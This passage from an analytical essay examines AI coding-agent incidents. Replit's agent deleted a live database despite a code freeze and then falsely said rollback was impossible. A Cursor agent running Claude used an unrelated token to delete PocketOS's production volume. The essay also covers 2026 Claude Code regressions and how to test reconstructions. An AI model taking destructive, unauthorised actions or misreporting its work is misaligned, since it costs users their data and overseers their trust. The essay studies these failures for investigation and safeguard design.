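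After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. According to him, it claimed that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. By 19 July he had found that the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent and started again from nothing, its false statement would have done him more harm than the deletion did.

Lemkin complained that Replit didn't cleanly separate the preview, staging (test) and production (live) versions of an application. Replit later separated development databases from production ones. This protects live data even if the model ignores an instruction, because the agent normally works on a database that customers don't depend on. A rerun in the current product therefore starts from different conditions. If the agent no longer deletes live data, that may only show that the separation works.

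### What a leaked Replit prompt could settle

If someone could show that the undated Replit prompt in x1xhlol's collection was the one the agent used on the day of the deletion, it would help most in explaining the agent's false claim about rollback. If the prompt said that rollback didn't cover databases, the agent was repeating its vendor's mistake. If the prompt described rollback correctly, the agent contradicted its instructions. If the prompt didn't mention rollback, the model may have made the claim up or taken it from a tool result.

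The prompt could also show whether Replit told the model to ask before changing a database, and whether it advised the model on requests to stop work. Either detail would help explain why the agent kept working during a freeze.

But no version of the prompt could show which database the agent's commands would reach, because that depends on the connection details in Lemkin's project. It also couldn't show whether the database tool's code was supposed to wait for approval, and it wouldn't contain the freeze, which was part of the conversation. The work had gone on for days, and we don't know how much of the conversation was still in the model's context when it deleted the data.

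An outsider could give a model the leaked prompt, connect it to a disposable database and tell it to freeze changes. If the model deleted the data anyway, that would show that a freeze given in conversation isn't reliable with that prompt and model. This finding would be useful, but mostly about the model. Lemkin's customers would want to know why the agent could reach live data at all, and answering that requires Replit's records.

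### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

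The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It used `curl`, a general command-line program, to send a single request to Railway's API, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so those were deleted too, and the newest backup PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were.

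The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent*. Crane posted his account on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". Some reports, such as The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly give the date of his post as the date of the deletion. The AI Incident Database entry adds that Railway later helped to recover the data and improved its safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which appeared before the recovery, calls the destruction irretrievable. It mostly retells Crane's post, so it doesn't independently confirm his account.

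Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says that Railway gave every token full authority, including permission to delete volumes, and didn't warn him when he created it. Railway's API also required no confirmation. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they put every customer at risk. If his account is accurate, that seems reasonable, because a token limited to changing domains would have prevented this deletion regardless of the model, the prompt or Cursor's settings.

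He also says that PocketOS had two safeguards on the agent's side, Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules, and that both "failed simultaneously". But both were instructions to the same model, so a misjudgment that led Claude to ignore one would probably lead it to ignore the other. Together they gave PocketOS much less protection than two independent safeguards would have.

### What Cursor's settings should have done

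Crane doesn't say which of Cursor's run modes was on, and this is the largest gap in his account. The documentation closest in date to the deletion is a copy of Cursor's *Terminal* page from 10 May 2026, sixteen days later. It lists three modes: Run in Sandbox, Ask Every Time and Run Everything. Cursor confirms elsewhere that these were the modes before version 3.5, which came out on 22 May.

By default, Cursor ran commands in the sandbox with no network access. Where network access was on, the standard settings allowed connections to a list of common developer sites, such as GitHub and the main package registries, but not Railway. With these settings, the request to Railway should have failed inside the sandbox, and Cursor would then have let the user skip the command, run it without the sandbox, or run it and approve it for the future.

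If the documentation also describes the version PocketOS had, one of the following must have happened:

- The agent was in Run Everything mode.
- Somebody approved the command, either on the day or earlier by adding it to the list of approved commands.
- PocketOS had changed the network settings so that sandboxed commands could reach Railway.
- Cursor's permission code failed.

The second and third are easy to imagine at a company that used Railway every day. The fourth is possible too. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop. An investigator who assumes that code always enforces its rules will blame the model or the user for some of the vendor's bugs.

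Crane writes that there was no confirmation step, but he is describing Railway's API there, and it isn't clear whether he also means a dialog in Cursor. He quotes Cursor's claim that its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop actions that would destroy production environments, but doesn't say whether PocketOS had any of them switched on. Cursor also had a setting called File-Deletion Protection, but its name and description refer to files, so it probably wouldn't have detected a web request that deletes storage on another company's servers.

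PocketOS could answer these questions by publishing its settings. Researchers can't answer them from a copy of Cursor's prompt, however accurate, or by rerunning the request in the current editor. Cursor introduced its classifier, Auto-review, as the recommended default on 29 May, five weeks after the deletion. If today's Cursor blocks the same request, the reason may be the classifier, which PocketOS didn't have.

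### Whose rules the agent quoted

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. Its answer quotes two rules. One is "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" The other begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", gives force pushes and hard resets as examples, and makes an exception for commands that the user explicitly requests. (A force push can overwrite the shared history of a project, and a hard reset discards changes that nobody has saved to that history.)

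Crane says that the rules are consistent with both Cursor's documented prompt language and PocketOS's project rules. He doesn't print the project rules or say which rule came from which source. The first was probably PocketOS's own, because a vendor is unlikely to swear at its model in a commercial product. (After Windsurf's cancer prompt, one shouldn't be too certain about what vendors will write.)

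The git rule reads like a vendor's text, and its closest published match is in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Code. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* lists an almost identical line among the git rules that Anthropic added in September 2025, and suggests that the new rules were responses to real incidents. Cursor is another company's product, so the match doesn't show that the line was in Cursor's prompt.

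The line could have got into the agent's answer in at least three ways. Cursor may have used similar wording in its system prompt or in the definition of its command-line tool. Somebody at PocketOS may have copied it into the project's rules. Or Claude may have reproduced it from training. Crane's remark about Cursor's documented language makes the first explanation the most likely, but he doesn't quote the document he means.

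The dated copies of Cursor's prompt from March and September 2025 can't settle this, because both are more than seven months older than the incident and name a model other than Opus 4.6. Finding the line in either copy would make the first explanation more likely, but if it were in neither, Cursor could still have added it by April 2026.

Taken literally, the git rule didn't apply, because the agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway and didn't use git. In its answer, the agent applied the rule by analogy, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push". Crane refers to Cursor's "don't run destructive operations" rule, which is broader than anything in the text the agent quoted.

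If the rule covered the deletion, Claude disobeyed a clear instruction, and adding more instructions of the same kind probably won't help much. If the rule covered only git, whoever wrote it may not have considered an agent that can delete a company's storage through an API, and a broader rule might have helped. Claude Code's auto mode now has such a rule. By default, its classifier blocks the deletion of databases and similar resources that Claude didn't create in the session, unless the user named them.

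The rule against guessing did apply to API calls, since it isn't limited to any type of action. But a model that treats a false assumption as fact won't apply the rule. According to the agent's answer, it assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. An instruction to look up which environments use a volume before deleting it would have given Claude a specific step to follow, and compliance would have been easier to check in the trace.

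### Why the confession is weak evidence

Crane presents the agent's answer as a confession "on the record, in writing" and as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them come from the chatbot itself.

The model wrote the answer after the deletion, when its context would normally have included the rules, the command, the result and Crane's question. That was enough to write a convincing confession without any memory of what had produced the command, and we have no particular reason to think the model had such a memory. A different model, given the same conversation, might well have written something similar.

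Still, the answer isn't worthless, because parts of it make claims that an investigator can check:

- The quoted rules were either in the model's context or not. A record of the request would settle this.
- The agent says that it didn't read Railway's documentation or check whether the environments shared the volume. The tool calls in the trace would show whether this is true.
- It says that Crane never asked it to delete anything. His messages would show that.
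- It says that it deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch. No record of its actions can fully confirm this, although earlier messages might support it.

Crane publishes the command and the answer but not the rest of the session, so readers can't make any of these checks. The statement about motive is the hardest to verify.

Replit's agent shows how wrong such statements can be. It told Lemkin that it had made "a catastrophic error of judgement" and violated his explicit instructions, but it also told him, falsely, that it had destroyed every version of the database. Since the agent exaggerated the damage it had done, its admission of guilt can't be trusted just because it was against its own interest. It is simpler to suppose that the model produced both statements because they suited a conversation about a disaster. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions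 on a 100-point scale, but no rating could have helped him identify the cause.

An outsider could test how much an agent's confession depends on what happened. They could take a recorded session in which the agent deleted nothing, insert a deletion and its result, and ask a model why it deleted the data. If the model says that it guessed, ignored its rules and should have asked first, it can confess to something it didn't do. The test should include a neutral question as well as an angry one, since a user who has just lost a database may phrase the question in a way that invites an apology.

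Text the model wrote before the deletion is better evidence of why it acted than text it wrote afterwards, because the deletion couldn't have influenced the earlier text. If the reasoning just before the API call mentions a staging volume, the agent's later claim that it acted on a mistaken assumption becomes much more believable. Even a summary of that reasoning is usually better evidence than a full explanation written afterwards.

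### What a rerun of PocketOS would need

Crane's post doesn't describe any attempt to rerun the task. A faithful rerun would need the version of Cursor from 24 April, set up with PocketOS's run mode, approved commands and project rules. It would also need the project's files, including the one that contained the token. Most of this belongs to PocketOS, not Cursor, so an outsider would need PocketOS's cooperation more than a leaked prompt.

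The tester would also have to replace Railway with a harmless imitation that accepts the same requests and gives the same replies. Railway has changed its safeguards since April, so even a willing customer couldn't run a safe or accurate test on the real service. The imitation should report that a deletion succeeded, because a refusal would give the model a chance to reconsider that it didn't have then.

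With less cooperation, an outsider could still test whether the wording of the rule mattered. They could give Opus 4.6 a staging task with a credential mismatch, leave a fake token in an unrelated file, and vary only the rule in the prompt. One version would forbid destructive git commands, a second would forbid any irreversible action the user hadn't requested, and a third would contain neither rule. If the model deleted the imitation volume about as often with the git rule as without it, but less often with the broader rule, that would suggest the git rule was too narrow. If the broader rule made no difference either, that would strengthen the case for relying on permission code instead of the prompt.

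## Settings, context handling and live experiments that no copy of the prompt shows

A coding agent can get worse while its prompt, tools and permission rules all stay the same. This happened to Claude Code twice in the spring of 2026. Anthropic lowered the default effort setting at the beginning of March, and later that month a programming error made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning. Even a perfect copy of the system prompt wouldn't have helped anyone find either change. (The third change that Anthropic later blamed, the length limits of 16 April, was in the prompt.)

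### Parts of a request that aren't prompt text

Claude Code sends the effort setting as a separate field of the request. It also sends headers, which are short fields that specify how Anthropic's server should handle the request. It uses one header to request that the server return none of the model's reasoning text, and another to request that the server delete some of the older reasoning before the model receives the conversation. A recording of the conversation as it left the user's machine can therefore contain material that the model never received. Anyone who records requests should keep the headers as well as the text, so that they can tell when this may have happened.

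To reduce cost and delay, Anthropic's server caches a processed copy of a recent prompt for a limited time and reuses it if the next request begins with the same text. Caching doesn't change what the model receives, but it gives the vendor a reason to shorten the history once the copy has expired. Brunelle reports in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse* that an update in early April cut the copy's lifetime from an hour to five minutes. Anthropic fixed this as a bug, but also described it as part of optimisation work that lowered total costs.

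Companies also run live experiments on some of their users. In April Anthropic briefly tried removing Claude Code from the Pro plan for new subscribers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Fortune (2026) reports that this was a test on around 2 per cent of new sign-ups. An experiment on context handling is much harder for users to notice than a missing product. For example, d4rkp4ttern describes code in the leaked Claude Code source that clears old tool results after a pause, behind a feature flag that is off by default.

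### The default effort, 4 March to 7 April

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users complained that the model reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort, and on 4 March Anthropic made medium the default.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and made the effort selector more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. It reversed the decision on 7 April. By 23 April, the newly released Opus 4.7 defaulted to "xhigh", a level above high, and every other model defaulted to high.

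Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had made the change quietly, while a company spokesperson pointed out that it was in the changelog. Anthropic had also announced it in a dialog inside the program. But one user wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that he hadn't known about the new default until the quality of the output collapsed, and that he lost about a day of work as a result.

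An outsider who reran his task on the default settings of late April would have run the model at a higher effort setting than he did. The default also differs between products. In Peter_Jaeger's *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone replied that Cursor's default for the same model is high. The safest way to rerun an old session is to work out what the default was on that date, for that product and account type, and then set the effort explicitly.

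### The fault that discarded earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can later see why it made an edit or ran a command. On 26 March Anthropic began deleting older reasoning when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the cached copy had expired and the server would otherwise have to process the whole history again, so the deletion made the first request after the break cheaper.

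Claude Code was supposed to delete older reasoning once per break, but an error made it repeat the deletion on every turn until the user closed the program. Each request carried a header named `clear_thinking_20251015` with the setting `keep:1`, so the server kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

The following invented example shows how this could affect a session. It assumes one block of reasoning per turn, and the user takes a long lunch after the second message.

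| Time | User's message | The model's reasoning | Earlier reasoning it should receive | With the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:30 | "Discounts come out wrong, please fix" | A: keep prices in cents, because the accounts export reads them | None | None |
| 11:40 | "Add a test" | B: test a discount of zero, which crashed the old code | A | A |
| 13:00 | "Let customers pay with gift cards" | C: check for negative balances, because refunds can cause them | B | B |
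| 13:10 | "Reject expired cards too" | D: check the expiry date first | B, C | C |
| 13:20 | "Tidy up the gift-card code" | E: which of these checks are necessary? | B, C, D | D |

(The fourth column assumes that A stays deleted after lunch. Anthropic writes that Claude Code would then "resume sending full reasoning history", which could also mean that A comes back.)

The damage builds up as the session continues. At 13:10 the fault had removed only a thought about an old test, and the user probably wouldn't have noticed. At 13:20 the model still has the user's messages, its own edits and the results of its tool calls. It can read the line that checks for a negative balance, but it no longer has the reason for the line, so it might delete the check as unnecessary. The user would then see an agent undoing its own work.

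The fault was worse if the user sent a message while the model was using a tool. The message started a new turn, so the model also lost reasoning from its current task. Anthropic says Claude continued "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".

Deleting reasoning also changed the earlier part of the prompt on every turn, so the cached copy no longer matched. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast. The misses may also have been the best clue outsiders had. If a session's cached tokens fell after a long break and didn't recover, something was changing the history on every turn, though the token counts couldn't show what it was.

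Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April, in version 2.1.101. The version whose source leaked on 31 March came out while the fault was live, so the leaked files probably contained at least part of the cause, but it would have been hard to find. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code changes responsible. Opus 4.7 found the error when it also had the other relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

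### Why Anthropic couldn't reproduce it

Even with the source code, the server and user reports, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff.

The fault was hard to reproduce partly because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which is common for users and rare in tests. Willison had 11 Claude Code sessions open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and he estimated that he spent more time in sessions he had left for an hour or longer than in new ones. Someone who opens a new session for each task might never have seen the fault.

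Two unrelated changes also hid the fault. One was a message-queuing experiment that ran on Anthropic's server and applied only inside the company. Anthropic doesn't explain how this experiment hid the fault. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most terminal sessions, so Anthropic's staff didn't catch it even when they tested the same version that customers had.

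It isn't clear whether the display change protected most customers in the terminal too. If it did, the fault would mainly have affected the remaining terminal customers and people who use Claude Code's machinery in other ways, such as through the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were affected.

Outsiders would have had more trouble than Anthropic, because they can't see or turn off the experiments that apply to their account. Suppose an experiment hides a fault in nine sessions out of ten. If the server chooses sessions at random, an outsider who runs the task ten times has about a 35 per cent chance of missing the fault. If it chooses whole accounts, that chance rises to 90 per cent, because ten runs from one account are no more informative than one. Asking several people to run the task is therefore better than running it many times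 alone.

Tests through Anthropic's API would have missed both changes, which were in Claude Code, not the API. A benchmark that calls Opus 4.6 directly sends its own effort setting and history. Its scores could have stayed level through March and April, and people might have concluded that Claude Code's users were imagining the decline. An automated benchmark that ran Claude Code itself could have detected the lower default effort, but it would have missed the lost reasoning unless it paused for an hour in the middle of a task.

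Now that Anthropic has published the header's name and setting, anyone can recreate the fault through the API by sending the header with that setting in every request. Before Anthropic published them, they would have had to guess that reasoning was going missing.

### Laurenzo's complaint and the data behind it

At the beginning of April, while both problems were still present, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained about Claude Code on GitHub, writing that Claude couldn't be trusted with complex engineering. She posted as StellarAccident, and people identified her because she had linked to the account on LinkedIn, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. By then, users were exchanging anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*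 (2026).

Her complaint stood out because it came with a long analysis. The developer Ben Vanik also posted the full text on GitHub, under the name benvanik, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The analysis covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning, from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote it from Vanik's logs and ended with a plea to "give me back my ability to think".

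Some of its measures compare three periods:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

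Vanik also wanted to know how much the model was reasoning, but the reasoning text began to disappear from his logs on 5 March and was completely gone from 12 March. Each reasoning block still had a signature. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form and that only Anthropic has the key. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the lengths of the two had a correlation of 0.971, so the analysis uses the signature's length to estimate the length of the missing text.

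By this estimate, the median block shrank by 67 per cent, from about 2,200 characters in the period up to 8 February to about 720 in late February. Laurenzo and Vanik inferred that Anthropic had cut reasoning and then hidden the text so that users couldn't see the cut. In StanAngeloff's *Issue* on Hacker News, a user called noxa, who says he wrote the analysis, called the hiding deliberate.

The analysis is strongest on tool calls. Claude Code logs every file the model reads or edits, so counting reads and edits doesn't require guessing about hidden reasoning. Editing more files without reading them first is also a plausible cause of bad code.

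But the sample is narrow for its size, because the logs belong to one developer, although TechRadar calls the analysis the company's. The first period is also small, with about 1,160 edits (calculated from the percentages), compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March.

Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. By then about a quarter of the requests came from subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for jobs such as research. If a subagent read a file and the main agent edited it, the count might show an edit without a read. The analysis contains no explanation of how such cases were counted.

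Other figures in it are weaker still. It reports 173 occasions after 8 March on which a script caught Claude stopping early or making excuses, and none before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour, so the zero may only mean that it didn't exist yet. (The daily counts add up to 176 and the counts by category to 149, so somebody should have checked Claude's arithmetic.)

The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. When signatures are grouped by hour of the day, the longest median was 2.6 times the shortest before the text disappeared and 8.8 times the shortest afterward. The two longest medians in the later period came from 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks, and 6 a.m., which had 50. Without these two hours, the later ratio is also 2.6.

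### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News that the header behind the missing text, `redact-thinking-2026-02-12`, only hides reasoning from the display. The model reasons as before, but the server saves time by not preparing a summary of the reasoning. Cherny pointed out that locally stored logs don't contain the reasoning when this header is set. Claude may therefore have wrongly concluded from the logs that the model hadn't done the reasoning.

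He seems to be right about the header, and McCanna also found signatures without text in the logs. But this doesn't explain most of the analysis. The estimate relies on signatures, which remained when the text disappeared. The 67 per cent drop came in February, when the logs still contained text for every block. Hiding text from the user also can't change how many files the model reads before an edit.

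Cherny offered two other causes for the drop in February. One was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn and became the default when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. The other was the lower default effort, which can't explain a drop in February because it took effect in March. Cherny dated that change to 3 March, a day earlier than Anthropic's later account.

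Cherny told another user that the complaint looked like "a fairly clear default effort issue", and users objected that Anthropic had closed it too soon. They had a point, because Cherny was writing around 6 April, when the fault that discarded reasoning had been live for about eleven days. Noxa also wrote that he had been using maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. He doesn't say when he chose those settings, but if he used them for the whole period, neither of Cherny's causes applies to Noxa's logs.

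A few hours later Cherny got better evidence by reading the transcripts of five sessions whose identifiers a user called JamesSwift had sent him. Every request had used high effort, so the default effort level wasn't responsible. The model hadn't reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, such as the version number of a payment company's API, and it was correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. JamesSwift did, but soon reported more poor results, while another user said the change made a huge difference.

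Cherny could match each false statement to the amount of reasoning on that turn and confirm the effort setting from Anthropic's own records, which an outsider couldn't easily have done. With Vanik's method, a turn without any reasoning has no block to measure, so it wouldn't lower the median.

### Checking both accounts against the dates

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 launches with adaptive thinking as the default |
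| Week of 16 February | Vanik's files read per edit fall to 2.8, from 5.2 the week before |
| Late February | Estimated length of reasoning is 67 per cent below the starting level |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort drops to medium |
| 5 to 12 March | Reasoning text disappears from Vanik's logs |
| 26 March | The fault that discards earlier reasoning begins |
| 1 April | Vanik's data end |
| 7 April | Anthropic restores the higher default effort |
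| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the fault |

Anthropic's explanation of 23 April confirmed that users had reported real problems in Claude Code, but it doesn't confirm Laurenzo's account of February. The earliest of the three changes it described came in March, after most of the decline in Vanik's figures. The fault that discarded reasoning overlaps with only the last week of his data.

His figures don't support the suspicion about hidden text either, because the model doesn't seem to have reasoned less when Anthropic hid it. The estimated median was 560 characters in the first five days of March, when almost all the text was still visible, and 600 after all of it was hidden. The median also didn't clearly drop when the default effort changed, which fits noxa's statement that he had chosen his own setting.

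Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. The starting level of 2,200 characters comes from 30 January to 8 February, and Cherny dates the launch of Opus 4.6 to 9 February. But if Vanik switched to Opus 4.6 when it came out, the analysis compares two different models, and the new one may have reasoned less or read fewer files. The analysis doesn't separate its results by model. The number of files read per edit had also begun to fall before the launch, from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, although the January figure covers only a few days.

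Anthropic's final explanation doesn't mention adaptive thinking, even though Cherny had publicly blamed it for JamesSwift's failures. JamesSwift had been using high effort and dates his first serious problem to 20 March, six days before the fault began, so none of the three confirmed changes explains that problem. It may have been an ordinary error that he would have forgotten in a better month, or adaptive thinking may have caused it.

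Willison concluded from Anthropic's explanation that "the models themselves were not to blame". That is reasonable for the problems Anthropic found, but it doesn't settle what happened in February. A few people also complained about Opus 4.6 in other products, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, where Claude Code's settings and faults didn't apply. Those complaints are anecdotal, and the other products may have had their own problems. But if several products did get worse when they adopted Opus 4.6, the model would be the most likely cause.

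Anyone with logs from January and February could check this by counting files read per edit separately for each model, but few users will still have those logs. According to Noxa, Claude Code deletes logs after 20 days by default, and he recommends raising that setting to 365.

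## Running a reconstruction and reading the result

Suppose the web shop's agent, while removing the duplicate customers, empties the live customer table without asking. The owner gives an outsider the session file and a copy of the project. The outsider also has a leaked copy of the vendor's system prompt and suspects that one line in it, "Don't ask questions that you can answer yourself", caused the deletion. A fair test compares several versions of the agent and runs each many times, because running the request once in a rebuilt scaffold would settle very little.

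### Four arms

Researchers call each version in such a comparison an arm. This test has four:

- the current product, as the vendor ships it
- the reconstruction, with the leaked prompt and the best available tool definitions and permission rules
- the reconstruction without the suspected line
- the bare model with minimal tools, here a one-sentence instruction and a command line

The bare model's command line has to reach the database, otherwise this arm could never fail.

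The model, effort setting, project files and user's messages should be the same in every arm. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the project and acts on a disposable database. Runs from different arms are best mixed in random order, in case something changes on the vendor's server.

If the agent asks for approval, a script can reply with the answer the owner gave, or with the same answer every time, and record the question. The outsider should count the deletions the model requests separately from those that take effect, because a line in the prompt can influence only the requests.

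The outsider should also define the failure before the first run, for example as any statement that deletes a customer who isn't a duplicate. If the definition leaves room for judgement, two people should classify the runs without knowing which arm each came from. Zhao and colleagues had two annotators label every failed run in their study. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, both annotators worked from the same draft by Claude, which probably made them agree more often.

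### Checking the reconstruction on ordinary tasks

Before testing the failure, the outsider should check whether the reconstruction behaves like the product on ordinary work, such as fixing a failing test or adding a field to a form. The table gives invented results for 30 such tasks. It splits the product's runs in half to show how much the numbers vary when nothing has changed.

| Average per session | Product, half of the runs | Product, other half | Reconstruction |
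| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File reads | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Uses of the search tool | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Commands | 6.1 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Requests for approval | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Round trips to the model | 21 | 22 | 22 |

This reconstruction reads files as often as the product does, and its sessions are the same length. But it searches through the command line instead of the search tool, perhaps because its tool definition is missing an instruction to prefer the search tool. It also hardly ever asks for approval, so its permission logic is too permissive. If the outsider ran the failure test now, the reconstruction might carry out deletions that the product would have asked about first.

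Session length is easy to measure badly, partly because studies count steps differently. Zhao and colleagues count a round of reasoning and action as one step, whereas Majgaonkar and colleagues count the reasoning, the action and its result separately, so the same session could have ten steps in one study and about thirty in the other. Majgaonkar and colleagues also found that failed attempts were longer than successful ones and varied more in length. A reconstruction that fails more tasks will therefore tend to have longer sessions, so it is better to compare only the successful ones.

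Differences between log formats can also look like differences in behaviour. SWE-agent's logs sometimes lack a structured record of a tool call, so Majgaonkar and colleagues had to infer the command from the text.

Comparing which files the agents edit is a weaker check. In the same study, the agents found the right files in 72 to 81 per cent of cases even when they failed, so agents with quite different scaffolds could easily edit the same files.

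If the outsider adjusts the reconstruction until its numbers match the product's, they should check it again on new tasks, because it may fit only the old ones. A few tasks should resemble the failure without being dangerous, such as deleting ten rows from a test database. Ordinary bug fixes may never trigger the rules that govern deletion, so a reconstruction can match the product on every bug fix and still behave differently when it can empty a table.

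### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, "fails" means that the deletion happens clearly more often than in the arms with a dash.

| Product | Reconstruction | Line removed | Bare model | What the pattern supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Fails | – | – | The line contributes to the failure in the reconstruction and is a good candidate in the product |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | – | The line isn't necessary; something else in the scaffold contributes |
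| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The model does this without the vendor's text |
| Fails | – | – | – | The reconstruction lacks something important, so removing lines from it reveals little about the product |
| – | Fails | – | – | The line can cause the failure, but the current product lacks it or compensates for it |
| – | – | Fails | – | The line prevents the failure; the original session may not have had it |
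| – | – | – | Fails | The scaffold suppresses a tendency of the model, or the minimal tools encourage the failure |
| – | – | – | – | The failure is rare or absent under these conditions |

When a failure such as deleting data appears only in the bare model, the minimal tools may be responsible, since a command line lets the model reach things that the product's tools might not. The result alone doesn't show that the model deletes data by nature, or that the product is safe. To test whether the tools are responsible, the outsider can give the bare model the product's tool definitions but not its prompt. If the deletions stop, the tools made the difference. If they continue, the product's prompt or permission logic was probably preventing them.

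Even then, the result doesn't rule out the product as the cause of the original failure. The part that suppresses the failure today may have been missing from the owner's session because the product was an older version, a user setting had turned that part off, or the scaffold had shortened a long conversation.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose each run fails independently with probability *p*. The chance that none of *n* runs fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

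| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 29,956 |

Most companies would not accept an agent that destroyed data in one session out of a hundred, yet an outsider who ran it 20 times would probably never see the failure. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 runs, which take about 50 hours of computing time at ten minutes each.

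The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when nothing has gone wrong. The 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5 per cent chance, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 30 runs, that is about 9.5 per cent. So "I tried it 30 times and couldn't reproduce it" is compatible with an agent that fails in about one session out of 11. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.)

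One failure in 30 runs doesn't give a precise rate either, since the standard exact 95 per cent interval is 0.08 to 17 per cent. The failure can happen under those conditions, but it could be too rare to matter or common enough to be a serious defect.

These formulas are too optimistic if the runs aren't independent. Thirty runs from one account may all be assigned to the same group in a hidden experiment, like the one that kept Anthropic's staff from seeing Claude Code's fault.

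### Starting from a recorded session

With the owner's session file, the outsider can send the model the recorded conversation up to a chosen point and let it continue from there many times, instead of running thousands of sessions from the beginning.

It is better to start the reconstruction just before the decisive error, such as when the agent mistook the live database for a test copy. Half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied were beyond recovery by about step 12. If the outsider starts at step 15, the run will often be past saving whichever prompt the model gets, so removing the suspected line will seem to have no effect.

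Starting late in a session makes the failure common enough to study with a few dozen runs, but the measured rate isn't the rate for whole sessions. The whole-session rate is the chance of reaching the starting point multiplied by the chance of failing from there. If one session in 1,000 reaches that point and the agent deletes the table in 20 per cent of those, the whole-session rate is one in 5,000.

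However, if the line causes harm early, by making the agent less likely to check which database it is using, runs that begin after that check won't show the effect. The outsider may also be unable to restore the model's earlier reasoning, which the vendors encrypt. And the current product may not let anyone load a conversation and continue it, so the outsider may be able to compare only the two versions of the reconstruction.

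### Comparing two arms

Suppose the outsider runs each version of the reconstruction 40 times from the same point. The model deletes the table in 8 runs with the suspected line and in 1 run without it.

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. It assumes that the line makes no difference and asks how often chance alone would put the nine deletions so unevenly into two groups of 40. The probability that eight or nine of them land in the group with the line is

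[C(40, 8) × C(40, 1) + C(40, 9) × C(40, 0)] / C(80, 9) ≈ 0.014,

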